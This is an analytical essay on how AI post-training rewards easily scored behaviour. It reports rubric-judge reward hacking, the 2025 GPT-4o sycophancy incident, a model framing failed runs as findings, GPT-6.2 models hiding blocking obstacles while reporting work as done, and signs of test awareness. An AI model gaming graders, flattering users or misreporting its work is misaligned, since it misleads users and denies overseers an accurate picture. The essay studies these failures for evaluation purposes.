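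In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in medical and science rubrics. The team works at Scale AI, which sells training data, and includes some of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and measured how much of this credit three leading models unanimously rejected.

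With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. Many of the judges' mistakes were mundane, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini to a similar extent, so the problem was not limited to small models.

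HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, also diverged. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, although its reward kept rising. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

This result conflicts less with Plesner and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of their twelve judges, and in their initial screening it cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 under the same settings. A judge can therefore be cheap compared with leading models and still resist much of the exploitation that GPT-4o-mini allowed.

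A stronger judge may also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with non-reasoning judges easily learned to exploit them. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores even from a stronger judge, but by writing replies that misled it, and these replies also misled the judges on Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark. Testing with a second judge is therefore weak protection, much as a second translation metric often repeats the first one's mistakes.

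Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it answer, and measure how likely it would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises while training is working. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the answers highest, so a developer could use the peak to decide when to stop training.

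### Preferences for length and style

A judge's bias toward long replies is especially easy to exploit, since a model can nearly always write more. Recent measurements of this bias disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of conversations and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them, roughly a tenth of what studies from around 2023 reported. It cautions that the result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length.

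Two studies from November 2026 found larger effects. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators in several languages and found that the judges favoured longer replies by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. The gap ranged from 11.3 points more for GPT-4o-mini to 2.0 points less for Phi-4-mini. When people rated two replies equally good but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 69% of the time.

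Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of these wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one was only about one word longer on average but still won 57% of the time. They had no human verdicts to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of either figure was bias.

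Swapping the order of two summaries of similar length also changed the judge's preference in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judge call a tie and assess each criterion before deciding roughly halved these inconsistencies. Order matters most when developers use a judge to choose between two replies for preference training. In most rubric training, the judge scores one reply at a time, so length and style are the greater concern.

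Both studies that compared length bias across individual judges found it strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues' results relied on this judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' models exploited it most. Newer judges seem less biased, but even a small bias can matter once a model trains on it. Human raters might not solve the problem either, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and elaborate formatting sway people as well as models.

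### Full marks for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked whether an accurate judge would be enough. They had the three leading models compare the medical model's answers before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

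| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more like answer B in the warfarin example. They grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Such answers could still score higher because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer needs, but not every way in which an answer might mislead someone.

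The change in safety disclaimers is the most relevant result for alignment training. By weight, the model met 26% of the disclaimer criteria before training and 60% afterwards, the largest rise of any category, but its safety rating fell slightly. The rubric was meant to encourage safe advice, but training mostly produced more warnings instead.

The rubric-free ratings are open to dispute. The researchers instructed the judges to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the trained model, and no doctors compared the full answers. The researchers also trained only one model in each setting and did not vary the share of penalties, so they couldn't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

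HealthBench's doctors put 22.5% of the rubric weight on avoiding faults. On HealthBench prompts where neither judge called a tie, judges with and without the rubric chose the same winner 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the training rubrics. More penalties may therefore bring a rubric closer to an overall judgement, although the prompts also differed.

Good penalties are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties, called pitfall criteria, from their rubrics, the trained model's score was unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating the mistakes a model will make, which takes human intuition and expertise. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model isn't always trained on the same criteria.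 This could make a model less dependent on particular criteria, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### What a judge can recognise in a single reply

Judge models make it less necessary to leave behaviours such as admitting ignorance out of training. A rubric for the question about the dog's medicine could easily include "says that the dose depends on the dog's weight", and a judge could check this in seconds for a fraction of a cent.

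Flattery is harder to score with a rubric. A criterion such as "points out that the business plan has no source of income" is easy to check, but somebody must first find the flaw in that plan. "Does not flatter the user" would fit every prompt, but then the judge model has to work out how much praise the plan deserves. Gunjal and colleagues found that training a model with a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than using a separate rubric for each question, because the fixed list missed what mattered in each case. Most of the effort therefore moves from scoring replies to working out what a good reply to each prompt would contain. A model can do some of this work, but its rubrics were better when it started from a good answer.

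Nobody has a reference answer for advice that serves someone a year later. A judge can check whether a chatbot encouraged a lonely user to call a friend, but not whether the user called or felt less lonely afterwards. Dependence on a chatbot may also build up over months of replies that each look kind and sensible. Giving the judge the whole history would cost more but help it detect repeated flattery or growing isolation. The history would still leave out most of the user's life.

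A developer can still write a rubric for "supports the user's wellbeing", fill it with phrases that a caring reply might contain, and train on it cheaply. The dataset would then include the behaviour, but the model might learn only the phrases, as the medical model learned to add disclaimers. Using judges to score other behaviour of this kind carries the same risk.

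## Evidence from deployed models

If developers mostly train behaviours they can score automatically, released models should do best on work that a program can check and worse on work that takes judgement. Lapses in conduct should also appear mostly in behaviour that was not scored during training. Companies rarely publish the rewards they used, so it is easier to find a pattern in released models than to identify its cause.

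### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

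*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but its chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A script can count empty answers, but working out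 that a faulty set-up caused them requires questioning one's own experiment.

The same model scored at or near the maximum on several well-known tests with clear right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff at Epoch again graded the models' work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The table compares average scores for the two companies' leading models.

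| Company | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, OpenAI's new model scored higher than its predecessor on the index but did no better on this work, while Anthropic's improved on both. A technical limit that all models share can't explain that contrast. Differences in training might, but the scores don't show which ones matter.

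On research tasks, the models in the November round tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model as a judge to supply the missing scores would therefore be rewarding the weaker work.

The claim that no model passed any task needs some qualification. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make models look inadequate.

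### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published its own figures on how well agents do its researchers' work. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

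The claim about ease of scoring predicts this division of labour, but the division is only weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI's staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and a company might want people to make those decisions no matter how good its models were.

In its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

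The order of those two figures is surprising if ease of checking determines what models do well. Engineers can test serving code for correctness and measure its speed, while somebody watching a training run must judge whether an odd-looking curve matters. The difference may have other causes. Serving code may have to fit into a large private system unlike any public training task, and most training runs may need no intervention, which would make them easy to monitor. Either way, knowing that a program could check a kind of work isn't enough to predict how well models do it.

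Models can also remain far behind people on tasks where a computer can score every attempt. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game with a long series of decisions and an unambiguous result. In six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, the rapid progress one would expect on a checkable task. But at the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

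### A growing gap or a delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. Their project, CRUX, tests agents on long, messy tasks. When frontier agents wrote research papers for it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but a single round of rejections can't show that it is growing. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

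Hong and colleagues see similar failures more as a delay. They expect models to reach the human standard on one task after another, as they already have with basic charts. In an earlier version of the exercise, Epoch's Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he took from his own job, but forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

The two views disagree less about the results than about how to measure the gap. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 98% on maths and from 50% to 65% on research judgement. The gap has narrowed from 40 percentage points to 33. But the model's mistakes have fallen by 80% in maths and only 30% in judgement, so by that measure the gap has widened. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so a comparison in percentage points will tend to show the gap closing whatever happens to the underlying abilities. A measure with no upper limit,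 such as how long a task the model can finish to a professional standard, would be more informative.

The harm from omission depends heavily on whether the gap is a delay. If judgement improves a year later than maths, users lose a year of better advice. The loss would last longer if reinforcement learning kept improving checkable skills while judgement improved only through imitation and transfer, since imitating people is unlikely to make a model much better than its examples. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% in Epoch's tests is evidence against a ceiling at today's level, but it doesn't rule out a higher one.

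Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed by the latest models than Kapoor and colleagues are. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, he judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but these weaknesses were harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of earlier models. If he is right, they will also be harder to turn into rubric criteria, and the remaining weaknesses will increasingly be those that are hardest to train away.

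### Other reasons for a gap

Open-ended tasks may simply be harder. A research report has to meet many requirements at once, and a weakness in any of them can make an editor send it back. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Such a gap would appear even if developers had trained judgement and calculation equally hard.

Pretraining data also contains far more code and worked maths than records of a researcher choosing between experiments or a designer deciding what to leave off a chart. Models could therefore begin post-training with weaker judgement than coding or maths ability, whatever the developer then rewards. Controlled training experiments can rule out this explanation in a way that comparisons between released models can't.

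Poor measurement can also hide real progress or show progress that didn't happen. Epoch's average comes from a small number of tasks with one attempt at each, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could move it noticeably. Rankings also depend on which tasks a test includes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, although Astra was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

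Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, one of the subjects where automatic scoring is most advanced. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a milder version of the same weakness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a record 170 on Epoch's index for maths but 164 for software, three points behind Fable 5.1. Both companies have access to the same kinds of automatic checks, so ease of scoring can't explain why one is ahead in maths and the other in software.

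### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-documented lapse in conduct came with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

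OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

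Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The table gives an invented example of how this can happen. It scores two replies to someone with a poor business plan, using different weights for user feedback.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
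| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User feedback | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with 20% weight on feedback | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with 30% weight on feedback | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total with 40% weight on feedback | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight from 20% to 30% still leaves the candid reply with the higher score, so a developer who tested only that change would see no harm. A second increase of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead, and training then favours flattery. This can happen even when the feedback is informative. OpenAI still describes it as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

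OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the feedback signal. Other factors may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. It also quotes Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. The emergency change to the system prompt quickly removed much of the problem, but this doesn't establish that the original message was the cause, because new instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training.

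### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Results from automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about language models, estimates that these checks produced hundreds of signals.

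None of the tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal it, because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. Translation researchers found the same weakness when they used one metric both to choose translations and to grade them.

Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand noticed that it "felt" slightly off, although they weren't looking for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to these impressions and released the model. An easily collected metric thus influenced both the model's training, as a reward, and the decision to release it.

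The episode involved both substitution and omission. The company used quick approval as a substitute for helpfulness in training, and it didn't test for a behaviour that its own published guidelines, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged. A thumbs-up isn't strictly an automatic metric, because a person gives it, but developers can collect it so easily that they are tempted to rely on it in much the same way.

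OpenAI was adding tests for sycophancy within days of withdrawing the model, which suggests that it had lacked one earlier because it hadn't made testing a priority, not because of the cost. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made any of them part of the release process. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had become much more common over the previous year.

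The company also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a launch. It planned to add an optional trial phase for interested users and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

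OpenAI said in its first account that it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what users need than an immediate thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's reassurance might be very satisfied with the chatbot after a year.

### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

By 2026 OpenAI was testing more kinds of honesty. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a September report on the model's safety tests, includes tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI could therefore see how some of this behaviour had changed when it released two successors in November.

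According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception".

Suppose a manager asks for a summary of sales from four regional files, and one file is missing. A model that summarises the other three and reports the job as done has given no false numbers, but the manager will think the total covers the whole company. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a news headline that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. The headline doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than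 one from 30% to 60%.

This wasn't an omission from testing, since OpenAI looked for the behaviour and reported it. The cause in training is unknown, and at least three explanations fit:

- **Omission:** The training tasks may have given no credit for reporting an obstacle, so the model had nothing to gain by mentioning one.
- **Substitution:** A judge model may have preferred reports that sounded complete, so training favoured the appearance of finished work.
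- **A reward for brevity:** OpenAI advertises that the new models get better results with fewer output tokens. If training penalised length, a sentence about a missing file would be an easy one to drop.

The third explanation would also involve a metric that is easy to compute, but the problem would be the weight on length rather than the lack of a score for honesty. OpenAI could distinguish the three explanations by training copies of one model with different rewards, as researchers did with unanswerable questions.

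OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these failures. The models seem able to detect and report obstacles in many cases but don't do so by default. Similarly, an instruction made reasoning models decline unanswerable questions more often. This fix is easy, but a company that uses the models outside Codex may need to write similar instructions itself.

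Users' complaints give some support to substitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most feedback on the model was negative. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly". This closely matches the claim about behaviour that is easy to score, but Mowshowitz is a commentator interpreting users' reports, without access to the graders OpenAI used. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the models nice to work with and said it would prioritise this in later releases.

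Even the reassuring test results are open to doubt. In an earlier post on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more reliably when it suspects a test, its ordinary users will see more failures than the scores suggest. He argues that tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so conduct may have got worse even when the score is unchanged.

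The system card also reports that OpenAI noticed the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and partly fixed the problem before release by adjusting how the models handle high-risk requests. The company could do this because it had earlier test scores to compare with.

### Which failures become public

We can't tell from GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 how common such failures are, because the public hears about only some of them. Developers may fix the faults their tests catch before release without anyone outside the company knowing, and faults that nobody tests for become public only if users notice them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and the sycophancy was obvious enough that users complained within days. If the update had made lonely people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over a year, OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw it.

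Published cases also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI features prominently in the evidence because it has described its mistakes in unusual detail, which doesn't show that its models behave worse than others. Its accounts give the company's own view of how a failure happened, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check. For a fair count, developers would have to choose a set of behaviours before training a model, record which of them had a reward or a test, and publish how all of them changed.
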